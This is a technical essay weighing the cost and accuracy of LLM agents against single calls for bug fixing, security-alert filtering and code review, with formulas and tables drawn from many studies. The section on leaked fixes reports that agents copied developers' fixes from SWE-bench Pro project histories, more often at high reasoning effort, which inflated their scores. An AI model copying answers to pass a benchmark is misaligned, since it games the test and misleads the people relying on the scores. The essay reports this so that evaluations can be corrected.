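Severity justifies an agent only if the agent is more likely than a single call to get the item right. Severity is the harm a wrong answer does, while difficulty is the chance that the answer is wrong, and the two often differ. A password left in public source code is a severe problem, but a single call that sees the line will nearly always recognise it, so an agent adds almost nothing. A chart label that is sometimes one pixel out of place may take an agent 30 steps to trace, but few teams would pay much for the fix.

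### How much a missed defect must cost

Suppose an agent costs Δc more per item than a single call and raises the share of correct decisions by g, and each wrong decision costs the team L. The extra spending pays when

g × L > Δc

For bugs in the invented example, Δc is $0.74 and g is 0.40, so the threshold is the $1.85 that each extra fix costs.

The threshold is much higher for security alerts, because most alerts are harmless. Suppose that 5% of alerts are real, and that the agent recognises 80% of the real ones and the single call 60%. Per 100 alerts, the agent then catches four real flaws and the single call three. The agent costs $74 more for those 100 alerts, so it is worth using only if a missed flaw costs more than $74. If only 1% of alerts were real, the threshold would be $370.

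Fewer false alarms can pay for the agent by themselves. Suppose the single call sends 30% of the harmless alerts to an engineer and the agent sends 10%, and each review costs $10. If q is the share of alerts that are real and r is the cost of a review, the agent pays when

q × (rise in detection) × L + (1 − q) × (fall in false alarms) × r > Δc

The second term is 0.95 × 0.20 × $10 = $1.90 per alert, which is more than the $0.74. Engineers also have to review the extra real flaws that the agent flags, which costs $0.10 per alert. The team therefore saves $1.06 per alert even if missed flaws cost it nothing.

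For very severe items, the agent's price hardly matters. If a missed flaw would cost $10,000, catching one more flaw in every 10,000 items covers the $0.74 per item. The choice then depends on whether the agent is more accurate, and in some tests it was less accurate. Agents without tools showed no reliable gain in finding vulnerabilities, for example when Astekin and colleagues had four of them discuss each C function.

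### Filtering false security alerts

Security scanners read code without running it and report possible flaws, but many of the reports are wrong. One Java test program stores a user's input in a table under one key, reads a fixed value from a different key, and runs a system command with the fixed value. Two scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, wrongly report that an attacker could control the command, because they track data going into and out of the table but not which key it belongs to. A person can see the mistake by reading a few lines of the code.

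*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested whether agents can do this filtering on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, about half of which contain a planted flaw. Four scanners together flagged 98.3% of the harmless programs. The study then used three agent harnesses and a single call to recheck the flagged programs, each with three models. The table shows the share of harmless programs that were still flagged afterwards.

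| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 23.0% | 20.4% | 11.2% |
| Aider | 14.3% | 20.3% | 13.2% |
| OpenHands | 14.9% | 16.3% | 15.8% |
| SWE-agent | 6.3% | 14.1% | 13.1% |

SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 cost about $0.15 per alert. Compared with a single call, it saved engineers about 17 reviews per 100 harmless alerts, worth $1.67 per alert at $10 a review. Aider cost $0.05 per alert with the same model. It took one round per alert, so it was close to a single call.

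With DeepSeek, the agents did worse than the single call. Xiong and Zhang examined 145 harmless programs that the single call judged correctly but SWE-agent misjudged. In many cases, the agent had stopped checking the reported flaw and started looking for others, such as error messages that might reveal too much.

Removing false alarms is only useful if the agent still reports real flaws. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 dismissed 314 of the 1,411 programs that did contain a flaw, or 22%. The errors were concentrated in a few types of flaw. It missed about 1% of SQL injections, in which an attacker slips database commands into ordinary input, and 2% of command injections. But it missed 77% of the programs with weak encryption and 85% of those with weak hashing, often treating the problem as a matter of good practice rather than a vulnerability. Xiong and Zhang did not run the single call on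 these programs, so it is unclear which method misses more.

Suppose a team lets this agent close alerts with no human check, and 50 of every 1,000 alerts are real. At the OWASP rates, the agent would close about 11 real flaws and save about 900 reviews, worth $9,000. After paying $150 for the agent, the team would come out ahead only if a missed flaw costs less than about $800 on average, compared with having engineers review every alert without error. The team could keep most of the saving at much lower risk by letting the agent close injection alerts and sending encryption and hashing alerts to a person.

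Xiong and Zhang also sampled 50 CodeQL alerts from real Java projects, 19 of them real flaws and 31 false alarms. The counts below are calculated from their percentages. The totals vary, apparently because some runs gave no usable verdict.

| Model and method | False alarms removed | Real flaws wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, single call | 19 of 31 | 5 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
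| GPT-5, single call | 24 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| GPT-5, OpenHands | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| DeepSeek Chat, single call | 21 of 31 | 11 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat, OpenHands | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |

The paper's headline result on real projects is that agents can identify up to 93.3% of false alarms. That figure comes from GPT-5 in OpenHands, which also dismissed two-thirds of the real flaws. DeepSeek in OpenHands did worse by that measure but kept every real flaw. Compared with a single DeepSeek call, it left engineers nine more false alarms and 11 more real flaws to review. At $10 a review and about $0.03 per agent run, each additional real flaw kept cost roughly $18. The sample is small, but for severe flaws DeepSeek in OpenHands is clearly the better agent here, even though it removes fewer false alarms.

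The clearest result in favor of agents comes from 50 alerts in five C and C++ projects, whose flaws the developers fixed after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended. SWE-agent removed 21 of the 22 false alarms, while a single call removed eight. Each method dismissed one of the 28 real flaws. Xiong and Zhang then gave the single call every file that the agent had opened, and it still removed only eight. When they stopped the agent from opening other files, its share of correct verdicts fell from 96% to 44%. In this test, the agent did better because it could choose what to read next based on what it had already read.

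With a different prompt, modelled on an earlier filtering method, the single call removed more of the false alarms, 17 of 22, but it also dismissed nine of the 28 real flaws. A team that counted only the false alarms removed would think this prompt came close to matching the agent.

Additional static analysis is another alternative to an agent. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study of warnings in industry, found that a method combining a model with further static analysis removed 94 to 98% of false alarms. The most expensive model cost $0.12 per warning, while checking one by hand took 10 to 20 minutes, or $10 to $20 at $60 an hour. *ZeroFalse* (2025) uses one prompt that includes the full path the suspicious data takes through the code and a short checklist for that type of flaw. Its verdicts were more accurate than those from a prompt with just the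 warning and the nearby code.

Agents also look like good value on alerts about attacks on running systems. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested AIDA, a system that makes about four tool calls per alert, on 1,247 alerts. Of the 220 attacks of the two most common kinds, AIDA caught 217 and direct prompting caught 133. AIDA cost $0.109 per alert, and the cheapest method tested cost $0.016. AIDA therefore cost at most $116 more across all the alerts, or about $1.40 for each of the 84 additional attacks it caught.

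### Agents against conventional scanners

An agent can also search for flaws without a scanner, but the evidence so far favours running an ordinary program first and using a model on what it finds.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for loops in LLM-based software that can keep making paid model calls with nothing to stop them. In a typical case, the program asks a model for a plan, rejects the answer because of its format and asks again, with no limit on retries. Their tool, IAL-Scan, uses static analysis to trace these loops, then a model to discard doubtful cases. They compared it with Codex, which could explore each project freely, and with direct prompting, which sent the files to the model one at a time. All three used GPT-5.5 on 264 projects.

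| Method | Alerts | Confirmed faults found (of 68) | Tokens per project | Review cost per fault, at $10 an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAL-Scan | 74 | 68 | 4,200 | $10.88 |
| Codex | 140 | 50 | 141,900 | $28.00 |
| Direct prompting | 183 | 23 | 18,100 | $79.57 |

The comparison favours IAL-Scan because the 68 faults are the ones that it found. Reviewers who checked the other methods' extra alerts confirmed seven faults that IAL-Scan had missed. Even if Codex had found all seven, it would have 57 of 75 faults, compared with 68 for IAL-Scan, and its reviews would cost about $25 per fault. Codex also had only three minutes per project, and it hit that limit or an error in 75 projects. Direct prompting read little more than a third of the Python files, and only part of some of those. Both would probably have found more with more time and money.

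The static analysis alone took 3.8 seconds per project and used no tokens, but 272 of its 340 alerts were wrong. The model removed nearly all of the wrong alerts, but it was less consistent than the static analysis. When Hou and colleagues repeated the run twice, the model kept 64 of the 68 real faults the first time and 60 the second.

*Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (Yohn, Flancher and colleagues, 2026) concludes that they can't. The researchers compared Bandit, a free Python scanner, with their own program on three open-source projects with about 102,000 lines of code. Bandit took less than a minute per project. Their program took one to four hours and found at most a quarter of the medium- and high-severity problems that Bandit reported. On the project with the most such problems, it found no more than 3%. It also often named files or lines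 that didn't exist.

This result is weak evidence about agents, because the program had no tools. It made 224 single calls, one per file, to a small model on a gaming laptop. The study also treats Bandit's findings as correct and complete, so no model could score higher than Bandit. The models did flag a few plausible problems that Bandit had not, including a possible SQL injection. The safe conclusion is that a small model with one prompt is a poor substitute for a free scanner.

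### What automated code review costs and catches

Code review illustrates the trade-off because a review of the same change can cost a few cents or $25. GitHub estimates that its Copilot reviewer uses $0.05 to $1 of credit per review at its "Lite" setting and $0.25 to $5 at "Balanced", the default, plus a charge for machine time. According to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*, the company's service averages $15 to $25 per review and takes about 20 minutes. In that service, several agents look for different kinds of problems, and another step then checks their findings against the code.

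Suppose a $20 review replaces one that costs almost nothing, 5% of changes contain a serious bug, and the $20 review is 20 percentage points more likely to catch it. By the same arithmetic as before, the $20 review is worth its price only if a missed bug costs more than $2,000. A bug could cost that much in a payment system but probably not in an internal report.

GitHub's Copilot code review and Bugbot, the reviewer from the code-editor company Cursor, have both moved from pipelines to agents. Copilot switched in March 2026, and GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026) promises better findings and less noise but gives no figures. Bugbot began as a fixed pipeline that read each code change eight times, with the parts in a different order each time, kept the bugs found in more than one reading, and had another model check them. In *Building a better Bugbot*,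 Kaplan writes that switching to an agent in late 2025 brought larger gains than any other change to the product. Across 11 versions, the share of flagged bugs that developers fixed rose from 52% to over 70%, and the number of fixed bugs per code change rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. Kaplan doesn't separate the effect of the agent from the effects of newer models and 40 other experiments.

Cursor later reported that developers acted on 78% of Bugbot's comments, compared with 63% for Greptile, its closest competitor, 47% for Copilot and 31% for Google's Gemini Code Assist. Cursor ran the comparison itself and used a model to judge whether developers had acted on each comment. A pipeline can also score well on this kind of measure. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a ByteDance reviewer that uses a model to filter the output of a rule-based detector, and 75%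 of its comments were correct.

None of these figures include the bugs that a reviewer missed. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured missed bugs using 174 past code changes that each introduced a known bug. The best systems found about a third of the bugs. Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. A team that judged it by its comments would not notice how many bugs it missed.

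Pereira and colleagues also compared a single call with a loop in which the model criticises and revises its own review without using tools. The loop found more bugs with every model. It raised GPT-5-mini's score by 7 to 13 points, depending on which model judged the results. It raised GPT-5.2's score by 3 to 6 points, which could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini with the loop found as many bugs as GPT-5.2 did, but a much smaller share of its comments were useful.

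Giving an agent more freedom does not always make it a better reviewer. In *OpenCodeReview*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe a code reviewer from Alibaba that falls between a pipeline and an agent. An ordinary program chooses the files and the checklist for each. One agent per file then investigates with six tools whose output is capped in length. A separate model call, given only the change, then deletes any comment that the change contradicts. The researchers tested the reviewer on 200 real code changes with 1,505 comments that engineers had verified.

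| Reviewer and model | Comments written | Matched a verified comment | Share of the 1,505 found | Tokens per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview, Claude Opus 4.6 | 889 | 301 | 20.0% | 385,000 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5,980 | 435 | 28.9% | 5,664,000 |
| OpenCodeReview, GPT-5.5 | 728 | 234 | 15.5% | 422,000 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 266 | 74 | 4.9% | 525,000 |

Li and colleagues rank the systems by a score that weighs accuracy and coverage equally, and OpenCodeReview ranks first with every model they tried. Severity can change that ranking. With Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code found 134 more of the verified problems than OpenCodeReview and wrote 5,091 more comments. If an engineer spends two minutes, or $2, on each comment, every additional problem costs about $76 to find, plus the cost of tokens. That would be worth paying for problems that could take down a service, but not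 for untidy variable names. Engineers who have to read 30 comments per change may stop reading them carefully, so the real cost per problem is probably higher. Some of the unmatched comments may also be correct but missing from the verified list, which would lower it.

An expensive review can be poor value on a small change. claudefa.st, a guide to Claude Code, repeats figures from Anthropic's own use of its review service. Reviews found an average of 7.5 issues in changes over 1,000 lines and 0.5 in changes under 50 lines. If a large review costs $25 and a small one $15, that is about $3 per issue on large changes and $30 on small ones. But a short change can still be severe. The Django username bug was one wrong character in each of two lines.

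Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents should take over most reviews, because human reviewers catch few deep bugs, spend 10 to 15% of their working time on reviews, and can't keep up with the amount of code that agents now write. Monperrus would reserve human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which a person must be legally accountable. Pereira and colleagues instead conclude from the missed two-thirds that agents should assist human reviewers but not decide what to merge.

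Settling the disagreement would require knowing how many bugs a human reviewer would catch in the same changes, which neither paper measures. The evidence in *The End of Code Review* is mostly about agents' ability to fix bugs, which is a different skill from finding them. The projects had merged every faulty change in CR-Bench-v2, so any human reviewers had presumably missed those bugs. The experiment therefore shows that an agent adds something to human review, but not which of them is better alone.

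### How far to trust severity labels

To apply the rule, a team must know roughly how serious an error would be before choosing a method. Many severity labels are assigned too late to help. Anthropic's service adds them to its findings after the agents have run. In CR-Bench-v2, a model assigned the labels from the bug report and the eventual fix, neither of which exists when a reviewer first sees the change.

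Severity labels also don't measure difficulty. In CR-Bench-v2, the two GPT-5 models with the self-criticism loop found 46% and 49% of the bugs labelled high severity, but only 27% and 26% of those labelled medium, perhaps because severe bugs break something obvious. The two smaller open models showed no clear difference between the two severities.

None of these studies tests how often a severity label is right. Pereira and colleagues warn that the model may have assigned some of their severity labels wrongly. They had three expert developers sort 60 review comments into those that found the bug, those that made another useful point and those that did neither, and pairs of experts agreed on only 48 to 75% of the comments. Severity is probably at least as hard to agree on, since it depends on what might happen later.

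A doubtful severity label can still be useful if the team knows the average loss from missing a flaw with that label. Suppose one in ten of the real flaws behind alerts labelled "low" would cost $1,000 if missed, and the rest would cost nothing. A missed flaw would then cost $100 on average. This is above the $74 threshold in the invented example, so the "low" alerts justify using an agent too. If only one in 20 were that serious, the average would be $50 and a single call would be enough, as long as false alarms were not a concern.

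Facts that a team knows in advance are often a better guide than a severity label. GitHub recommends its more expensive setting for security-sensitive code, changes that affect several services and projects with strict quality standards. The type of alert is also known in advance, and in the OWASP tests it predicted whether the agent's verdict was reliable much better than any general accuracy score could. A team can check its own labels by having an engineer review 50 closed items marked "low" and estimate what each would have cost if nobody had fixed it. At $10 per review, this costs $500, about what the team would save by using a single call instead of the agent on 700 alerts.

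## Can a team tell in advance which items need an agent?

A team can tell only roughly which items need an agent. It can often judge how serious a mistake would be, but neither engineers nor models are good at predicting whether a single call will make one. One policy, called routing, is to predict anyway and send each item straight to the method that seems right for it. The other, called escalation, is to run the cheap method on every item and use the agent only if a checker rejects the result. Escalation can save almost as much money as accurate routing without any prediction, but it needs a cheap checker that rarely accepts wrong results.

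### How well people and models predict difficulty

Engineers estimated how long each bug in SWE-bench Verified would take to fix, from under 15 minutes to several hours. Bai and colleagues compared these estimates with the number of tokens agents used on the same bugs. The Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two rankings always agree and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.32. Of the bugs rated under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average bug rated over an hour. Of those rated over an hour, 11.1% took fewer tokens than the average bug rated under 15 minutes.

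Engineers' difficulty ratings seem more useful for predicting which items need a stronger method than for predicting token use. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, ran 36 open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified in the same harness. The newest small models did nearly as well as large ones on the bugs that engineers had rated easy, but much worse on the hard ones. Rating an item takes an engineer's time, though, and at $60 an hour, two minutes of reading costs $2, more than two of the hypothetical agent runs.

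Asking a model to forecast its token use costs less, but the forecasts are inaccurate. Bai and colleagues let each agent look around the codebase and run preliminary commands, then had it estimate its own token use without attempting the fix. The best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for the output tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which accounts for about 15% of the variation between bugs. Forecasts of input tokens, which make up most of the bill, were usually worse, and every model tended to underestimate its use.

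A forecast can also cost more than trying a single call. Forecasting with Sonnet 4.5 cost 32% as much as the task itself, and with two older Claude models it cost more than twice as much. At 32%, a forecast for the hypothetical agent run would cost $0.28, enough for two single calls. With GPT-5.2, forecasting cost under 6% as much as the task, but the forecasts were somewhat weaker.

An ordinary program could make the prediction instead. *DARE* (2026) predicts how difficult a repair will be from 151 features that a program can measure without running the code. But it defines difficulty as the rate at which several agents fail, so its score doesn't show whether an easier bug needs an agent.

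### Deciding during the run

A router can also choose again at every step of a run. In *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose before each step between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which costs a fifth as much. To label the training tasks, they ran each one five times with each model. One of their three tests was AppWorld, in which an agent writes code to operate apps such as Gmail.

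With GPT-4.1 at every step, the agent completed 66.7% of the AppWorld tasks, and with the mini model it completed 53.0%. With at most ten GPT-4.1 calls per task, the trained router completed about 65%. A rule that made no predictions and used GPT-4.1 for the first ten steps, then the mini model, completed 64.9%. With at most five calls, one version of the router completed 64.2% and another 59.0%, compared with 59.5% for the rule. Most of the benefit seems to come from starting a run with the stronger model.

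The router also did little to avoid hopeless tasks. Across the three tests, GPT-4.1 failed all five tries on about a quarter of the tasks, and about a quarter of the router's spending went to them.

Models without special training make these choices badly. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong et al., 2026) gave agents 304 question-answering tasks, a budget and a price list. For example, a local search cost 18 units and a deep-research tool cost 260. On 115 tasks that couldn't be solved without deep research, GPT-5.4 used it on none when the budget was too small to pay for it, on one when the budget was large enough, and on three when the budget was larger still. On 72 tasks where a cheap search was enough, Gemini 2.5 Pro bought deep research on 1.4% of them with a small budget and 19.4% with a large one.

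GPT-5.4 had the lowest average cost of the three models in this test but the highest cost per solved task, because it usually gave up or guessed. The tasks involved searching documents rather than code, and the agents may search code more sensibly. Still, writing a budget into the prompt isn't enough to make an agent spend it well.

Agents are also slow to notice that they are failing. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed finished runs step by step and asked the same model at each step how much more budget it would need, or whether success was impossible. The tests included SWE-bench and three environments outside coding. All five models underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. On failed runs, they still rated the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used.

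Ending each run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. In the invented example, where 30 of every 100 agent runs fail, that would save $7 to $17 and lose roughly two to four fixes. The team would save about $4 for each lost fix, which is not worthwhile if a fix is worth $50. The figures also appear to leave out the cost of asking the question at every step.

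### Trying the cheap method first

Escalating between models predates coding agents. FrugalGPT, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou published in 2024, called increasingly powerful models in turn and stopped when an answer scored above a quality threshold. Zhou and colleagues credit it with introducing these "cascades", which at first handled single questions.

Suppose the cheap method costs c1, the checker accepts its result for a share p1 of items, and the agent costs c2. The team pays c1 for every item and c2 only for the rejected ones, so the average cost is

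c1 + (1 − p1) × c2

This is less than c2, the cost of always using the agent, when

c1/c2 < p1

In the invented example, c1/c2 is 0.12/0.86, or 0.14, which is below p1 (0.30), so escalation costs less than using the agent alone. It costs $0.12 + 0.70 × $0.86 = $0.72 per bug, compared with $0.86. With a perfect checker, it also fixes at least as many bugs. The total stays at 70% if the agent can fix every bug the single call can, and rises to 79% if the two methods' successes are independent.

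A perfect router would save an average of only eight cents per bug over escalation, by avoiding the single calls that fail. It would spend $0.12 on each bug the single call could fix and $0.86 on each of the others, or $0.64 on average. Also recognising the bugs that neither method can fix, and spending only $0.12 on them, would bring the average down to $0.42, but the models in *BAGEN* and the trained router were both poor at spotting hopeless tasks.

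Zhou and colleagues got a similar result when they used real runs to simulate a cascade. It starts with GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model, and restarts the task with the 355-billion-parameter GLM-4.7 after a failure or a timeout. On 466 bugs, the cascade used 16.4% fewer GPU-hours than the large model alone, with no loss in the resolve rate. The time limit helped because the small model usually finished quickly on bugs it could solve. A router that used the engineers' difficulty ratings saved 17.9%, but this comparison favors routing because a team would have to collect the ratings or train a program to guess them.

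Two costs missing from the formula make escalation less attractive. One is checking. If each check costs r, escalation adds a check for every rejected first attempt, so it beats the agent only when

r < (p1 × c2 − c1)/(1 − p1)

In the invented example, that is about $0.20, or 12 seconds of an engineer's time. If every attempt needed a $10 review, escalation would cost $17.72 per bug, while the agent alone would cost $10.86. Escalation therefore makes sense only if a program does the first check.

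The other is that c2 should be the agent's cost on the rejected items, which are probably harder and more expensive than average. Suppose the invented agent costs $1.00 on bugs the single call fails to fix and $0.53 on those it fixes, for the same average of $0.86. Escalation then costs $0.82, and the saving shrinks from 14 cents to four, because it avoids only the agent's spending on the easy bugs.

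### When the checker passes wrong answers

A lax checker stops escalation early, which makes it look cheaper than it is. If the checker accepted everything, escalation would cost the same as the single call, $0.12 per bug, and fix the same number of bugs.

The earlier example of lax tests, in which six of every 100 attempts pass with a wrong fix, is more realistic. The table assumes that the agent can fix every bug the single call fixes correctly and is equally likely to fix each of the others.

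| Invented figures, per 100 bugs | Cost | Correct fixes | Wrong fixes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call only | $12 | 24 | 6 |
| Agent only | $86 | 64 | 6 |
| Escalation | $72 | 61 | 12 |

Escalation saves $14, but it loses about three correct fixes and nearly doubles the number of wrong ones. If an undetected wrong fix costs the team more than about $2.50, the agent alone is the better choice. Tests that are too strict do less harm. If they rejected a fifth of the single call's correct fixes, p1 would fall to 24% and the cost would rise to $0.77, still less than the agent's.

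Without tests, a team might ask the model whether its own answer is right. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which tests when models hand a decision to a person, finds that models misjudge their own accuracy, so overconfident ones act on answers they should have passed to a person. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a method in which a model hands over partway through its reasoning. The method's cost depends mainly on how accurately the model estimates its own chances of success.

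Gao, Liu and colleagues' *AgentCollab* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. A small model reports at each step whether it is making progress, and a large model takes over for a few steps when it isn't. On a set of web-research questions in Chinese, the small model alone answered 18.3% correctly, the large model alone 34.6%, and the pair 33.9%, while running 1.36 times as fast as the large model. An adapted version of FrugalGPT reached 27.2%. But none of the paper's tasks involved fixing code, where a wrong fix often looks like progress, and being stuck is probably easier to notice than being wrong. The large model also plans the first steps of every run, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this alone may produce much of the gain.

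### Starting with low reasoning effort

The most detailed test of escalation varies the reasoning effort while keeping the model the same. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models at different effort levels on four benchmarks. The models answer AIME maths problems and GPQA science questions in a single call, and run as agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and a 44-item sample of SWE-bench Pro.

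Extra reasoning effort was often wasted on easy items. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. The ratios were smaller for agents built on the strongest models. With GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Pro, the average cost of such a task rose from $0.27 at the lowest level to $1.24 at the highest, partly because the agent took 28 steps instead of 15. Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money. In one comparison, the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna took 21.5 steps with no reasoning and 5.4 with a little, and cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning.

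Agents usually solved more tasks at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at low effort. On Terminal-Bench, Sol solved five more tasks at its highest effort level than at its second-highest, but failed eight that it had solved at the lower level. Much of this is probably luck, since Sun and colleagues ran each agent task once, and a check with four runs per task found such reversals about as often as chance would produce them.

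They then compared two ways of choosing the effort level for each task. In the first, the model read the task description and picked the lowest level it expected to work. This had no consistent advantage over picking levels at random. In the second, which they call "naïve laddering", the agent started at the lowest level and, if the result failed the check, tried again from scratch at the highest.

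Laddering matched or beat the success rate of always using the highest level, for every model on every benchmark. Its median cost saving was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on a corrected version of SWE-bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench it raised success for all eight models but lowered the cost for only four. Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3% while its cost fell by 30.5%, but DeepSeek V4 Flash's cost rose by 88%.

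### How leaked fixes inflated the value of effort

Sun and colleagues corrected SWE-bench Pro because agents could copy the developers' fixes from its project histories. Agents looked for those fixes much more often at high effort. Sol, for example, read the developers' fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at its highest. The corrected version removes the history and blocks most internet access.

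| Resolve rate on the same 44 items | Original, low effort | Original, top effort | Corrected, low effort | Corrected, top effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 77.3% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% | 79.5% | 56.8% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9% | 93.2% | 54.5% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.1% | 84.1% | 54.5% | 72.7% |

Higher effort no longer helped Sol and Sonnet 5 once the agent could not copy the answer, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek kept a gain of 16 to 18 points. The sample is small, so each score has a margin of error of about 14 points and the comparison between models is rough. But at top effort, all eight models scored 11 to 30 points lower on the corrected version than on the original. A team that chose its effort level from the original scores would have paid for an ability to copy answers, which doesn't help with its own bugs because nobody has fixed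 them yet. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a newer version of the benchmark meant to be harder to game, turns off the agents' web tools.

### The cost of waiting

The time an engineer spends waiting for an agent also costs money. Sun and colleagues valued it at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour and estimated the wait from the number of tokens the model had to write. With waiting time included, a task that cost $1.24 with Sol at top effort cost $4.62. Laddering with GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model of that family, saved 4.8% of the provider's bill on Terminal-Bench, but 19.5% of the total cost including waiting time. For Kimi K3, including waiting time reduced the saving from 30.5% to 19.6%.

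The estimate assumes that the engineer does nothing else while the agent runs, which is too pessimistic for most teams. It also leaves out the time that tests and tools take. Zhou and colleagues treat time as a drawback of escalation, because a task that fails the first attempt has to wait for the second. The average wait can still fall if most items finish quickly at low effort. Waiting time doesn't matter much for work that runs overnight.

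### What the ladder results depend on

These experiments checked fixes with the benchmark's own hidden tests. With that check, laddering keeps every success from the low effort level and adds every success from the high one, so it had to match or beat top effort everywhere. The informative results are the size of the gain and the cost. A team whose own tests let some wrong fixes through would gain less, as the example of lax tests illustrates.

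Laddering also gets two attempts, while fixed top effort gets one. Sun and colleagues tested how much this matters by letting every policy retry once after a failure, using public records of five models on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long coding tasks. The table shows three of the models.

| Model | Low effort, then low | Low effort, then very high | Very high effort, then very high |
|---|---|---|---|
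| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% at $0.03 | 57.1% at $0.31 | 70.6% at $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% at $1.69 | 76.8% at $3.80 | 79.9% at $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% at $3.81 | 59.0% at $10.99 | 64.2% at $17.61 |

With all five models, two attempts at very high effort solved more tasks than laddering, so part of laddering's lead in the main experiment came from the second attempt. Starting at very high effort costs about $73 for each extra task solved with Sol, but only about $0.87 with Luna, because Luna's low-effort first attempt almost always fails on these tasks. A team using Luna would do better to skip the first step of the ladder on work this hard.

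### Starting again is better than taking over

An agent that escalates to a stronger model can either hand over its unfinished work or discard it. Discarding it usually works better. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) compared the two options on SWE-bench Verified in *The Handoff Tax*, pairing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol. They switched models at seven points in the run and averaged the results over the tasks still unfinished at each point.

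| Approach | Haiku and Opus | Luna and Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 60.7% at $0.40 | 58.7% at $0.06 |
| Strong model only | 79.2% at $0.72 | 83.7% at $0.47 |
| Switch and pass on the full record | 69.2% at $1.61 | 67.5% at $0.36 |
| Switch and pass on only the edited files | 72.4% at $0.81 | 79.7% at $0.50 |
| Abandon the run and start again with the strong model | 79.2% at $0.90 | 83.7% at $0.51 |

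Passing on the full record recovered less than half of the strong model's advantage with either pair. With the Claude pair, it also cost more than twice as much as using Opus from the start, probably in part because switching models loses the caching discount on the record. Ganz and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's wrong turns also mislead the stronger one. By contrast, a cheap model that takes over from a strong one does better with the full record than without it.

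These switches happened at set points, whether or not the cheap model was doing badly, so they don't test escalation after a failed check. The formula can still give an estimate from the table's prices, assuming a perfect, free check. Letting the cheap model finish, then starting again with the expensive one if it fails, would cost about $0.68 per task for Haiku and Opus, against $0.72 for Opus alone. For Luna and Sol it would cost $0.25, against $0.47 for Sol alone. The second pair saves more almost entirely because of its price ratio. Haiku costs more than half as much per task as Opus, so it has to succeed more than 56% of the time to save money, while Luna has to succeed more than 13% of the time.

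### From a single call to an agent

Direct tests of escalating from a single call to an agent on coding work are hard to find. The coding experiments described here all escalate from one agent to another, and Zhou and colleagues note that earlier research on routing for code mainly covered single prompts. The case for trying a single call first therefore relies on the formula and on prices and success rates from separate studies.

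Those figures suggest that whether trying a prompt first saves money depends on how much the agent costs. DirectSolve, the whole-codebase prompt, cost about three times as much per bug as the CodeAct agent, so using it as the first step could never save money. Some agents cost only about $0.07 per bug, so a cheaper first step would save almost nothing. The case is strongest for a short prompt in front of an expensive agent. If the agent costs $2.67, as Claude Code with GPT-5.4 did on SWE-bench Pro, a $0.12 call pays for itself when it fixes more than about 5% of the items, or somewhat more if the agent would have fixed those items cheaply.

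A team can measure this on its own work by running both methods on 50 past bugs, which would cost $49 at the invented prices, plus the time to set up the tests. The team would need to record how many bugs the single call fixes and how much the agent cost on those same bugs, because escalation can save at most that amount.

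## How should a limited budget be divided?

A team that can't afford to fix every bug should spend each dollar where it adds the most expected value. If checking fixes is free and reliable, that usually means trying a single call on every bug, then running agents on the failures, most severe first. If a person has to check every attempt, it is better to run agents on a few well-chosen bugs.

### What the next dollar buys

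For each item, a team can do nothing, make a single call, run an agent, or try one after the other, all from the same budget. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a company's version of this problem, in which each kind of work gets one model and all of them share a spending limit. Mathematicians call this a multiple-choice knapsack problem.

With many small items, a simple rule comes very close to the best answer. The team divides the expected extra value of each possible purchase by its extra cost, then buys in order from the highest ratio down until the money runs out. In the invented example, suppose all bugs are worth the same, checking is free and perfect, and the agent can fix everything the single call fixes. Of every 100 bugs, the single call fails on 70, and the agent then fixes 40 of those, or 57%.

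| Purchase (invented figures) | Extra cost | Extra fixes | Fixes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
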